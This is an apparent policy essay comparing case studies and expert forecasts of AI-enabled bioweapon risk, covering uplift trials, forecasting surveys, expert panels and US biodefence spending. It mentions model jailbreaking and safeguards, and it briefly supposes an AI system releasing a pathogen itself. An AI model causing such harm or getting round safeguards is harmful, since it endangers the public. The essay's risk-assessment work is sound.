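Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses the Soviet anthrax weapon as a case study in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. The staff at Stepnogorsk lost time first because the written protocols had gaps and then because they had to adapt them. She infers that any written instructions, including an AI model's advice, will cause both problems. For any new technology, she would ask which stage of the work it helps, whether the help extends to other stages, what complications it brings and what expertise it demands.

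Case studies can also help identify remedies that a single percentage for the risk of an attack would not. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that export controls hinder a secret programme even if it finds other suppliers, because materials from several sources may not work together. Its staff then have to do extra research, which exposes gaps in what they know. She therefore wants more help for countries with weak export controls.

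A case study can explain why Stepnogorsk took five years, but it doesn't show how many of the next hundred groups would have the same trouble, or how many would overcome it.

### From a question to a number

A forecaster first defines an event precisely enough that people can later agree on whether it happened. She can then split the event into parts and multiply their probabilities, as Righetti did. Or she can ask for the probability of the whole event and how it would change under certain conditions, as the Forecasting Research Institute mainly did. Righetti and the institute both consulted subject experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions.

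The Forecasting Research Institute describes its July 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, as the largest ever of expert views on LLMs and biological weapons. It covers 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% only biosecurity and 17% only laboratory biology. The experts came from places including leading molecular biology laboratories, think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity.

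Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which tests in early 2026 showed that AI had reached a particular level of ability. Another set of questions added safeguards. The table gives some of the median answers from the experts, meaning that half of them gave a higher figure and half a lower one:

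| Scenario | Median estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' results were similar. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% converts into expected deaths as follows:

(1.5% − 0.3%) × 100,000 = 1,200 a year

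This is a minimum, because 100,000 deaths is the smallest epidemic that counts.

According to the experts, safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the added risk in the influenza scenario. Companies would have to keep their most advanced models private and protect them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), and major economies would have to make DNA suppliers screen both orders and customers. The 0.4% estimate therefore applies to a world with much stricter rules than ours.

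In the second and third rows of the table, the median estimate is slightly lower for half of all non-experts being able to make a live virus than for a high score on a written test, even though the first result should be more alarming. The difference may be noise. It may also mean that people asked to imagine several striking AI results give roughly the same answer, "about 1%", to all of them.

### Is the risk now 1.5%?

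OpenAI's o3 had matched the top virologists by April 2025, years before most participants expected. This does not necessarily mean that the experts would now put the yearly risk at 1.5%.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey that suggests otherwise. After o3's result was public, 77 people answered nearly the same question about 2028. Their median answer was 0.3%, the same figure the earlier experts had given without conditions. The two groups were different, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. Perhaps the second group hadn't heard about the test, or thought it mattered less than the first group had expected.

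Participants in the second survey later learned the results of Active Site's laboratory trial, in which AI helped novices less than most participants had expected. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues also asked what people would estimate if half of the novices with AI had completed the core tasks, instead of about 5%. The median estimate for 2028 was then 1.3%, only about four times as high, even though the novices' success rate was ten times as high. That makes sense if much of the risk comes from sources other than novices using AI. The survey counts laboratory accidents as "human-caused", and a government programme would also count, but a chatbot that coaches novices would have little effect on either.

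### The spread behind a median

Participants in the later survey disagreed widely about the risk, although their median estimate was 0.3%. A quarter put it at 0.005% or less (at most one such epidemic every 20,000 years), and another quarter put it at 1% or more (at least one every century).

When forecasts differ this widely, the choice of average matters. Suppose five forecasters answer 0.001%, 0.005%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. The median is 0.3% and the ordinary mean is 1.3%. The geometric mean, which forecasters often use for answers that differ by large multiples, is 0.09%. A government that considers each forecaster equally likely to be right should plan for 1.3%, because expected deaths depend on the mean, but about four-fifths of that figure comes from the 5% forecast.

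Righetti reports that participants in the July 2025 study disagreed widely on several component questions. Their estimates of how often people would succeed at making a virus covered several orders of magnitude. Their answers on whether anyone already knows of a virus design that could start an epidemic formed two clusters, one high and one low, and a median between those clusters would represent almost no one's opinion.

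The range had narrowed considerably by the end of the second survey. Parry and colleagues take this as a sign that evidence builds consensus, and they may be right. But participants had also seen one another's forecasts, and people sometimes move towards the group without learning anything about the world.

### How Righetti reaches 1%

Righetti's main estimate is that the yearly chance of a lone attacker or a group of up to five causing an epidemic is 0.15%, and that it would rise to 1.0% if AI passed two tests. The first test requires a trial to show that AI enables an extra ten in every hundred science graduates to make an influenza virus. The second requires AI to help graduates write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates satisfactory. Active Site's trial of mid-2025 models did not find an effect close to the one required by the first test.

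He makes separate estimates for three groups of people. The arrows in the table show what changes if AI passes both tests, and the last row multiplies the others together:

| | PhDs in laboratory biology | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
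| Share of those who could also do it in the real world | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Number per million who would try each year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected attacks a year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.0016 → 0.034 | 0.0005 → 0.010 |

The last row adds up to 0.008 attacks a year without AI and 0.057 with it. Righetti gives each attack a 20% chance of growing into an epidemic, so the yearly risk of such an epidemic is about 0.16% without AI and 1.1% with it. His own figures differ slightly because they come from 100,000 simulations.

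In this model, biologists with doctorates account for about three quarters of today's risk, which fits the common view among biosecurity specialists that trained people are the main concern. With AI, the biologists' share falls to about a fifth, and graduates without that training account for most of the rest. Biosecurity specialists and AI-safety researchers could therefore both accept the model, with the specialists describing the present and the researchers describing a possible future.

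Righetti's table also assumes that AI would double the number of less trained people who try, because an attack that looks more likely to work may tempt more of them. If that number stayed the same, the risk with AI would be about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. Nearly half of the increase therefore depends on a guess about how people would react to AI, which no test of a model can measure.

### Why his death toll is ten times as large

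Righetti expects AI to add 12,000 deaths a year, ten times the minimum of 1,200 that follows from the Forecasting Research Institute's study. Yet he expects a smaller increase in the probability of an epidemic, about 0.9 percentage points compared with the institute's 1.2. The totals differ because the minimum is calculated as if every epidemic killed only 100,000 people, whereas Righetti averages over epidemics of different sizes and gets about 2.5 million deaths per epidemic. With that average, the institute's increase of 1.2 points would mean 30,000 extra deaths a year.

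The same multiplication with Righetti's figures gives 22,500 extra deaths, but he published a total of 12,000. His published totals appear to be medians from his simulations, and a median gives little weight to rare, enormous epidemics. He found that most historical data imply an average between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but leaving out epidemics with more than 100 million deaths lowers this to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. So a forecaster's opinion about events that have almost never happened can change the total severalfold.

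The two estimates also cover different but overlapping sets of events. Righetti counts epidemics with as few as 10,000 deaths but leaves out those caused by states, larger groups or accidents. Adding the two estimates would count some epidemics twice.

Righetti's range for annual deaths with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft and made their own estimates. The experts included Kathleen Vogel, who had criticised the idea of a "biotech revolution", and Gary Ackerman, who studies unconventional weapons. The reviewers' median estimates were fairly close to Righetti's, with risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. They had read his reasoning and numbers first, which probably pulled their answers towards his. Even so, some reviewers' ranges did not overlap.

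The experts' medians are also hard to reconcile. Their estimate of the yearly risk tripled with AI, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their estimate of deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. A single person who gave all these estimates would have to believe that AI makes epidemics much less deadly. Probably nobody believed this, and the medians for the different questions came from different people.

### What happened in 2022

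*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites an early survey of this kind, an informal poll at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would wipe out humanity by 2100. The paper calls such estimates "likely highly subjective and unreliable" but still uses them as one of three rough approaches to estimating the risk.

The most ambitious attempt to forecast such risks before LLMs became widely used was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants made forecasts, explained most of them, and tried to change one another's minds. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the median biorisk expert ended with a 1% chance that an engineered pathogen would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by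 2100. The median superforecaster's estimate was 0.01%, a hundred times lower. For a pathogen that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters' median was only about four times lower, at 0.8% compared with the experts' 3%.

Only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey. The organisers had recruited some of the tournament's experts because they studied existential risks, so those experts may be more worried than most biologists. Participants also failed to close the gap between experts and superforecasters by persuading each other. Over the tournament, superforecasters cut their estimated probability of extinction from engineered pathogens roughly tenfold, while the experts raised theirs slightly.

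The experts' answers to narrower questions were harder to reconcile with their overall pessimism. Their median forecast was zero biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050, for both states and other groups, while the superforecasters' forecasts added up to about 0.2. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their overall estimates with specific routes to disaster, or were thinking of a route the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen itself.

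*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls the tournament's forecasts the "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes, but accepts that they could be wrong. They may be the best numbers from that time, but they differ by a factor of a hundred, which makes them a poor basis for a precise budget.

### Can anyone check such small probabilities?

One more year without a human-caused epidemic would be almost no evidence about the yearly risk, whereas weather forecasters can learn from their mistakes because they find out every day whether it rained. Rejecting a risk of 1.5% a year with 95% confidence would take about 200 years without an epidemic, and the technology would have changed completely by then. Righetti cites a similar warning from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government.

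Forecasters can check some parts of the estimate against results. So far, they have expected AI to pass the virology test later than it did and novices in Active Site's trial to do better than they did. These errors point in opposite directions, so they don't show whether the overall estimate is too high or too low.

Probability forecasts can also seem more precise than they are. Righetti's summary on GovAI's website gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, about 10,000 deaths and $120 billion in damage, while the full report gives a rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, 12,000 deaths and about $100 billion. These differences are trivial compared with the uncertainty, but a reader who sees only one set of figures could easily mistake them for measurements.

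### The probabilities inside a case study

Forecasters reply that people who rely on case studies also use probabilities, without stating them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that when a group lacks some of the necessary tacit knowledge, repeating past work becomes "very difficult or impossible". "Very difficult" could mean that 1% of Righetti's 20 million graduates could do it, which is 200,000 people, or that one in 100,000 could, which is 200 people. A government would respond very differently to those two numbers.

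Anyone who opposes a safeguard because the danger is small has also made a rough estimate, and stating it lets other people see which part they disagree with. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that the stages affect one another, but a forecaster can account for this by estimating the chance of success at each stage among people who succeeded at the previous one. Righetti, for example, raised his estimates of real-world success because anyone who manages the laboratory work is probably unusually capable. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection is still strong for large programmes, where the stages are linked in so many ways that hardly anyone could estimate the effects reliably.

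A very uncertain estimate can still settle some decisions. If a model is as capable as the one in Righetti's scenario, AI adds roughly 1,000 deaths a year near the bottom of his range. The filters cost $100 million a year and prevent half of the extra deaths, which is worth about $4 billion a year at his rate of $100 billion for 12,000 deaths. They are therefore worthwhile almost anywhere in the range. Regulation with the same effect that costs $10 billion a year would be worthwhile at his central estimate of 12,000 deaths, but not at the bottom of the range. A rough forecast is enough to decide on the filters, but deciding on the regulation requires going back to the individual terms of the estimate, where case studies can help.

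### Using a case to set one term

One place where they help is persistence. An attacker who gives up after a month is unlikely to learn much laboratory biology, so Righetti needed to know how long such people keep trying. He drew on a database by Rose Hadshar, who had read accounts of past plots and judged how many months each had taken. He combined this with other evidence, including the July 2025 survey, and settled on a simple pattern:

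share still trying after m months = 1 ÷ m

Of the people who put in at least one month, about a third would continue for three months, 8% for a year and 4% for two years.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's cases bear on the other half of the question, how long learning takes. The Belgian researcher she describes needed about a year to master a single preparation. If a novice also needed at least a year, 92% of attackers would give up too soon. The surveyed experts also expected learning to be slow, since their answers imply that 85% of successful graduates would have worked for six months or more. Righetti concludes that AI would have a large effect on the total only if it sped up learning enough for novices to succeed within three to six months. Forecasters can therefore use a sceptic's case about slow learning directly in their models, and a future trial could show whether AI shortens the time.

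Righetti also used cases to estimate how many people would try. He considered whether each person in past plots would plausibly have chosen an epidemic weapon if one had been within reach. Hadshar's database contained about two such cases among science graduates in 30 years, or roughly 0.01 per million people per year. He compared this with attempts to assassinate American presidents, which gave about 0.1. His final estimate for graduates, 0.03, lies between the two.

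This part of the evidence rests on only two cases, and it would disappear if a closer reading showed that neither person would have wanted a contagious weapon. On the other hand, many plots may never become public. For the poison ricin, public records show about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If the records miss the same proportion of would-be epidemic attackers, the 0.01 estimate should be about 0.3. Finding out which correction is right would require studying the plots themselves, including those that police and intelligence agencies have kept secret, rather than asking more forecasters.

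## Who counts as an expert on this risk?

Intelligence analysts are the people to study secret files on old plots, but the other terms in Righetti's formula call for expertise from other professions. A virologist can judge how hard it is to make a virus. Police officers and DNA suppliers know more about whether an attacker would get caught, and epidemiologists know how outbreaks grow. People who test AI models can say what information a model can provide, and historians of weapons programmes can say what went wrong for earlier groups. Nobody has spent a career in all of these fields, so anyone who estimates the overall risk relies mostly on other people's knowledge.

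### Doing the work and talking about it

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, have spent more than twenty years studying how much someone can know about a field they don't work in. Their paper *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) starts from the problem that politicians often have to decide before scientists agree.

Collins and Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work, such as running its experiments, and is the subject of *Expertise Revisited II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel). Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss that work competently without being able to do it. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) traces the origins of this second concept. Collins is the standard example of an interactional expert. He spent years among physicists who search for gravitational waves, and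 a review in American Scientist says he can discuss the subject well enough to pass for an expert, though he can't do the experiments or the mathematics.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley seems to have interactional expertise in weapons work, because she learned about it from the people who did it. Her interviewees have contributory expertise, but usually in one part of a large state programme. A superforecaster may have neither kind of expertise in virology.

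Predicting how well other people would do the work is yet another ability. The former Soviet scientist knew the work very well, but he at first misjudged how easily terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and later changed his mind.

### Who predicted the trial best?

The best direct test of this ability comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. Before the results of Active Site's trial of novices were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would finish all three core tasks. The table gives the median forecasts, and the last column divides the LLM figure by the internet-only figure:

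| | Internet only | With LLMs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Parry and colleagues also ranked everyone by accuracy on 12 questions about the trial. The top 15 included ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, but no virologists.

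The differences between the groups are uncertain. With only 17 virologists, the median is the ninth-highest answer. Even if they were a random sample of their profession, one could be 95% confident only that the profession's median lay between the fifth-lowest and the fifth-highest answer. None of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The closest was the virologists' higher forecast for the LLM group (p = 0.065). When the researchers repeatedly drew new samples from the answers, the three groups stayed in the same order more than 75% of the time, so the order could have changed in nearly a quarter of the samples.

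The ranking is somewhat stronger evidence. If the three groups had been equally good, the chance of finding no virologist in the top 15 would have been about 1.5%. But Parry and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off at 15 was arbitrary, and all 12 questions were about a single trial.

Neither chance nor dropouts in the trial explain the virologists' error. Five of the 76 novices with only the internet succeeded, which suggests that their true success rate was probably below 15%, half of what the median virologist expected. The trial counted 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures, but even if all nine successes in the trial came from the other 128 participants, their success rate was only 7%.

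The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found generalists and specialists about equally accurate overall on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers were known by mid-2025. This doesn't support the view that generalists usually beat specialists. As Williams points out, superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-run questions, so they may not do as well on risks decades away.

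### What the virologists got wrong

The virologists in this survey underestimated how hard their work is for beginners, expecting nearly a third of novices to succeed without AI or a teacher.

Experts may be overconfident about what an isolated novice can do for two reasons, neither of which has been tested. People who have done something for years may forget how many separate things they had to learn. Virologists also mostly see beginners who have chosen biology and work beside a supervisor, whereas the trial's participants had nobody to ask.

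The specialists who advised on the trial had similar trouble. Hong and colleagues consulted them and ran pilot tests, but still expected more beginners to succeed overall than did, and fewer to succeed at growing cells. Experts can therefore misjudge both which steps will stop a beginner and how many beginners will succeed.

The virologists did rather better at predicting how much AI helps. Their median forecasts imply that LLMs would make success about 1.3 times as likely, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. Using a statistical model fitted after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that LLMs made finishing the core tasks 1.32 times as likely. The agreement is partly luck, since the estimate's 95% interval runs from 0.69 to 2.35, and the ratio between two medians may not be what any particular virologist believed. Still, the virologists' main error was about novices, and their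 forecasts would not have badly misled an evaluator who only wanted to know how much difference AI makes.

Learning the results only slightly changed even the best forecasters' views of the overall risk. The median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.18% to 0.10% among the 15 most accurate forecasters, and from 0.3% to 0.2% among everyone who answered both surveys.

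Most respondents still expect AI to help a little more in future. Their median forecast for the LLM group was 7% if somebody repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that AI's scores on written tests have risen faster than most forecasters expected, so these figures could be too low.

### From 1% to 100%

Experts disagreed about the risk long before chatbots. In 2015 Boddie and colleagues published a Delphi survey in *Science*. Participants in a Delphi survey answer anonymously, review each other's answers, and can then change their own. *Risk* (2015), a repost of an Ars Technica article, reports that the 59 participants included current and former US officials, academics and people from industry, with backgrounds in biology, medicine, public health and security.

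They estimated the chance that a biological attack would affect at least 100 people within ten years. The answers ranged from 1% to 100%, and the average was 57.5%. The decade has passed, and no such attack is publicly known. That refutes anyone who answered 100%, but it is little evidence against the others, because even the average answer left a 42.5% chance of no such attack.

Participants with a background in biology gave lower estimates than the rest. This fits an earlier survey of life scientists by the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Bioterror Threat Perceived as Real but Low, Says Survey of Scientists* (2015), these scientists saw a potential but not overwhelming risk of a bioterror attack within five years. Most did not expect knowledge or techniques from legitimate research to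 make an attack easier in that time.

Biologists have tended to think an attack unlikely, while virologists overestimated what novices can do. These views are compatible if biologists think an attack unlikely mainly because they believe few people would want to carry one out. A virologist who works with dozens of capable people, none of whom has attacked anyone, may conclude that many people have the skill but few would misuse it. But the surveys involved different people and did not ask for reasons in a way that would confirm this.

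The anonymous interviews that 80,000 Hours published in 2024 show a similar range of opinion, in words instead of percentages. One expert thought AI "may really accelerate biorisk" and that nobody had good tools for managing it. Another called AI "obviously a big deal" but wasn't sure it mattered as much in biosecurity as in other areas.

The interviewees also had different dangers in mind. One wanted better protection for researchers who collect samples from wild animals. Another regretted the lack of work on measures that would help most against a highly transmissible virus with a high death rate. The interviewees could speak frankly because they were anonymous, but readers can't tell whether those who doubted AI's importance were bench scientists or officials, or whether they had tried the models.

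### How the choice of panel shapes the answer

If biologists and security specialists give different answers, the choice of panel partly determines the result. In the 2022 tournament, for example, biorisk experts and superforecasters differed a hundredfold on the risk of near-extinction. According to Williams, 14 people started the tournament as biorisk experts, including eight graduate students and one professor. Six worked on health security and the rest on subjects such as technology policy and computational biology, but none of the listed fields was virology or the history of weapons programmes.

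A headline could call groups with different backgrounds "experts". The people who answered the informal Oxford poll of 2008 were at a conference on global catastrophes, presumably because such disasters worried them, and *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* warns that the poll did not account for response bias. The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2025 panel had better credentials in biology, as 78% of its experts held doctorates and almost half had studied a branch of biology.

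Once an estimate is published, readers tend to forget who supplied it. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar surveyed security-policy experts, who on average gave a 32.6% chance of a biological attack within ten years. Johns Hopkins APL (2024), a critique from a university laboratory that does defence research, quotes a later work that used the survey to discuss how much to spend on protection. In the survey, 62% of respondents put the chance of a nuclear attack between 10% and 50%, and according to the later work, the top of this range would justify five times as much defensive spending as the bottom. The critique has a section on the survey's "uses and abuses", and its advice on formal surveys covers careful wording and identifying experts.

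Whether a panel agrees also depends on what it is asked. Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026), in *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence*, ran a Delphi process with 13 experts and reached consensus on recommendations such as better training and a stronger Biological Weapons Convention. They accepted a "tendential consensus", meaning broad agreement short of unanimity. Experts can agree on such recommendations without agreeing on how likely an attack is, and Sabra and colleagues describe only moderate agreement in the field about how close catastrophic misuse might be.

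Parry and colleagues avoided part of this problem by reporting each group's forecasts separately. If they had published only the overall median of 27%, readers would not have learned that virologists and superforecasters saw novices so differently. Asking each profession mainly about the stage it knows would be a further improvement, though someone would still have to combine the answers.

### Experts with secret information

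Some of the relevant knowledge is classified, especially about which groups want biological weapons and how much progress they have made. This secrecy causes problems even inside government, as a dispute over bird flu research showed. Scientists had altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread between mammals, and in 2011 the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether journals should publish the details.

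A PRI commentary (2016) criticises the board for controlling access to critical information, explaining little of its reasoning and concentrating on narrow technical issues. Intelligence agencies joined the discussion only after the board had issued its first recommendations, so the board initially judged the terrorist threat with little input from people who study terrorists.

The Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* found that intelligence analysts who assess biological threats had only limited, ad hoc contact with scientific advisers. It also found that many assessments, inside and outside government, gave too much weight to technical details and too little to the social and scientific conditions that affect what terrorists can do.

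Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to know how much weight to give an official's opinion. When the head of MI5 warns about AI and biological weapons, he may know of evidence he can't mention, such as a real plot, or he may be relying on the same published studies as everyone else. Secret evidence could also support the sceptics, for example if it showed that many groups had tried to make biological weapons and given up early.

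Classified knowledge also weakens methods such as the Delphi survey, in which participants are supposed to learn from each other. An official whose estimate rests on an intelligence report can share the estimate but not the reason for it, so the other participants can't judge whether to move their own estimates towards it.

### Specialists inside the bodies that test AI

One remedy is to have several professions work together from the start. The PRI commentary calls for intelligence agencies and social scientists to help assess biological threats. *Beyond the Binary* proposes rules for releasing AI models that anyone can download. It would have specialists from fields such as biosecurity work with government AI safety institutes to assess models, define the risks and set safety thresholds.

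Active Site's trial already worked partly in this way. Hong and colleagues consulted a board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, who advised on the design, considered the ethical risks of publishing, and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board. The planners still expected far more successes than the trial produced, so consulting a mixed board cannot replace running the trial.

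Based on the forecasts, an evaluation body might divide the work between virologists and trials with beginners. Virologists can tell whether a test question resembles a real laboratory problem, or whether a model's plan contains a serious mistake. They are less reliable at estimating how many beginners could carry out the plan, so trials are better for that.

Zhang and colleagues write that AI is reaching a point where "even human experts can no longer reliably evaluate LLM performance". Given o3's result on the Virology Capabilities Test, a virologist who disagrees with a similar model about a failed experiment could easily be the one who is wrong. Often the only way to find out who is right would be to repeat the experiment, so specialists who join an evaluation body will need access to a laboratory as well as to the model.

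## What did biodefence spending after 2001 leave behind?

Many of the senior specialists who could advise an evaluation body have lived through one alarm about biological weapons, which started before 2001. Clarke (1999), writing from the White House in *Finding the right balance against bioterrorism*, said that the president had launched the first US national defence effort against these weapons in 1998, and that many people already thought it exaggerated the threat. The September 11 attacks involved no biological agent, but the anthrax letters followed within weeks, and the attacks and letters together turned a small programme into a very large one.

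### From millions to billions

*Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (Leitenberg, 2005) reports that the US government spent roughly $150 million a year on biodefence in 1996 and 1997. It gives $414 million for fiscal year 2001, which ended less than three weeks after the September 11 attacks, and about $7.5 billion for 2005.

The journal *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism*, now *Health Security*, regularly published counts of civilian biodefence funding. The table uses the count in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013). The table's last column includes only programmes with no purpose other than biodefence, such as research on anthrax vaccines. The middle column adds programmes that also help with natural outbreaks and other disasters, such as grants to prepare hospitals.

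| Fiscal year | All civilian biodefence ($ billion) | Biodefence only ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2005 | 24.4 | 6.4 |
| 2006 | 5.8 | 0.7 |
| 2007 | 5.5 | 0.6 |
| 2008 | 5.5 | 0.6 |
| 2009 | 8.2 | 2.8 |
| 2010 | 5.7 | 0.4 |
| 2011 | 5.7 | 0.6 |
| 2012 | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| 2013 (estimate) | 5.9 | 0.5 |
| 2014 (request) | 6.7 | 0.8 |
| Total | 78.8 | 13.9 |

The middle column does not quite add up because of rounding. If Leitenberg's figure for 2001 was counted the same way, spending over the next four years averaged about $6 billion a year. The apparent jump in 2009 reflects a large sum that Congress released that year for Project BioShield to use over the following five years.

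### Three programmes

Companies have little reason to develop treatments for anthrax or smallpox, because hardly anyone buys them in normal times. Congress therefore set aside $5.6 billion through Project BioShield for the government to buy such products over ten years. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* reports that BioShield had added 11 new products to the national emergency stockpile, but that its success was still "a topic of considerable debate". Without an attack, no one can count how many lives the products would save.

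BioWatch samples the air in American cities for certain biological agents to give early warning of an attack. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has criticised it repeatedly. The Los Angeles Times (2012) describes a GAO report suggesting that Department of Homeland Security officials bypassed their own guidelines, first to acquire the system and then to plan a faster replacement. None of them could tell the auditors how the department had decided it needed the replacement.

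The Department of Homeland Security said BioWatch could detect an attack big enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) found that the department had never specified how well the equipment must perform to do that. The test results therefore could not confirm or refute the claim. Some of this uncertainty is unavoidable, because nobody can release a live pathogen over a city to test the samplers.

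BioWatch also raised 149 false alarms between 2003 and 2014, about one a month, according to a GAO count reported by the public radio station WFDD. At that rate, if a real attack happened once in 50 years and BioWatch never missed one, only about one alarm in 620 would be real. An early warning is useful only if somebody acts on it quickly, but a health official would reasonably hesitate to order mass treatment on those odds.

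The department cancelled the replacement for BioWatch in 2014, an upgrade in 2018 and a second replacement in March 2024, but BioWatch continues. DHS's *Homeland Security BioWatch Program* (2026) offered about $10 million in new awards this spring. According to AFCEA, a defence-technology association, the proposed 2027 budget would keep funding the system.

The select-agent rules cover a list of pathogens and toxins that someone might use as weapons. Laboratories that hold them must register and secure their stocks, and the government vets the people who have access. Research funding widened access even as these rules restricted it. After the anthrax letters, a panel of experts called for more specialised laboratories, and *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs* records federal construction grants for 13 regional and two national ones. Leitenberg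 cites a count of research grants from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases for six bacteria on the list, which rose from 33 between 1996 and 2000 to 497 between 2001 and 2004.

If the FBI is right about Bruce Ivins, the letters came from inside the biodefence programme. The government responded to them by paying many more people to work with dangerous organisms, which increased the number of people with the training and access that a novice lacks. The danger from insiders did not necessarily grow fifteenfold, because one scientist may hold several grants, the newcomers had to follow stricter rules, and no publicly known attack has come from one of these laboratories since.

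### Leitenberg's objections

Leitenberg, an arms-control scholar at the University of Maryland, wrote his critique for the US Army War College. His targets included Bill Frist, then the Senate majority leader, who in January 2005 predicted "an inevitable bio-terror attack" within ten years. Frist wanted a research effort that "even dwarfs the Manhattan Project", according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons*. No mass-casualty biological attack occurred in those ten years.

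Leitenberg accepted that the country needed some of the new defences, but he complained that people had "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" the threat, often through exercises in which officials practised responding to an attack. The organisers of one exercise, Dark Winter, assumed that each smallpox patient would infect ten others, although he gives the historical average as three. If nobody intervenes, one case leads to 243 new cases in the fifth round of infection at the historical rate, and to 100,000 at the rate the organisers assumed. The participants could hardly have contained an outbreak that grew so fast, whatever they did.

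He thought the exaggeration was harmful as well as wasteful. By his account, al-Qaeda's leaders became interested in these weapons because American officials had said in 1996 and 1997 how easy they were to make. He also feared that some of the new defensive research looked so much like weapons development that it would weaken the Biological Weapons Convention and encourage other states to do similar research.

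As biodefence grants grew, grants for diseases off the select-agent list, including tuberculosis, fell by 20% to 50%, although the new money might not have gone to those diseases otherwise. In a newspaper article, *Bioterrorism, hyped*, Leitenberg (2006) put the spending since 2002 at $33 billion or more. He thought the money was going to the wrong danger and argued that the government should have worried more about pandemic flu.

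The warning he preferred was also premature. He quotes the World Health Organization's Asia director, who said in February 2005 that the world was "in the gravest possible danger of a pandemic" from bird flu. The next flu pandemic came in 2009, from a different strain, and was much milder than people had feared. COVID-19 later showed that preparing for a pandemic had still been sensible, so a failed prediction about timing is not enough to discredit preparations for bioterrorism either.

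### Was the money wasted?

People who defend the spending can say that a country may insure itself against a disaster that never comes. The biodefence-only programmes cost about $1 billion a year on average. At Righetti's rate of $100 billion for 12,000 deaths, they had to save 120 lives a year to be worthwhile. Imagine that they would have saved 50,000 people in an attack that otherwise killed 100,000. They would then have been worth buying if the yearly chance of such an attack was at least 0.24%, or about one in 400. Even at exactly that level of risk, the chance of 14 years without an attack was 97%, so the quiet years can't show that the country paid too much. (This assumes the programmes would have worked, which GAO could not establish for BioWatch.)

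Another defence of the spending is that there was no attack because prevention worked. Al-Qaeda was trying to develop biological weapons in Afghanistan until American forces arrived in late 2001. The invasion presumably stopped that work, but it was not part of the biodefence budget. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calculated that less than 2% of federal bioweapons-related funding since 2001 was spent on preventing states and terrorists from developing, acquiring or using such weapons. BioShield and BioWatch mainly limit the harm after a release, so they can explain the lack of attacks only if they discouraged somebody from trying.

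The response to COVID-19 provides a better argument for the spending. American regulators first allowed the vaccines under an emergency use authorisation, which lets people receive a medical product before full approval. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* traces the American system for these authorisations to the biodefence effort that followed the anthrax letters. The federal agency that signed contracts for anthrax and smallpox products also helped to pay for COVID-19 vaccines.

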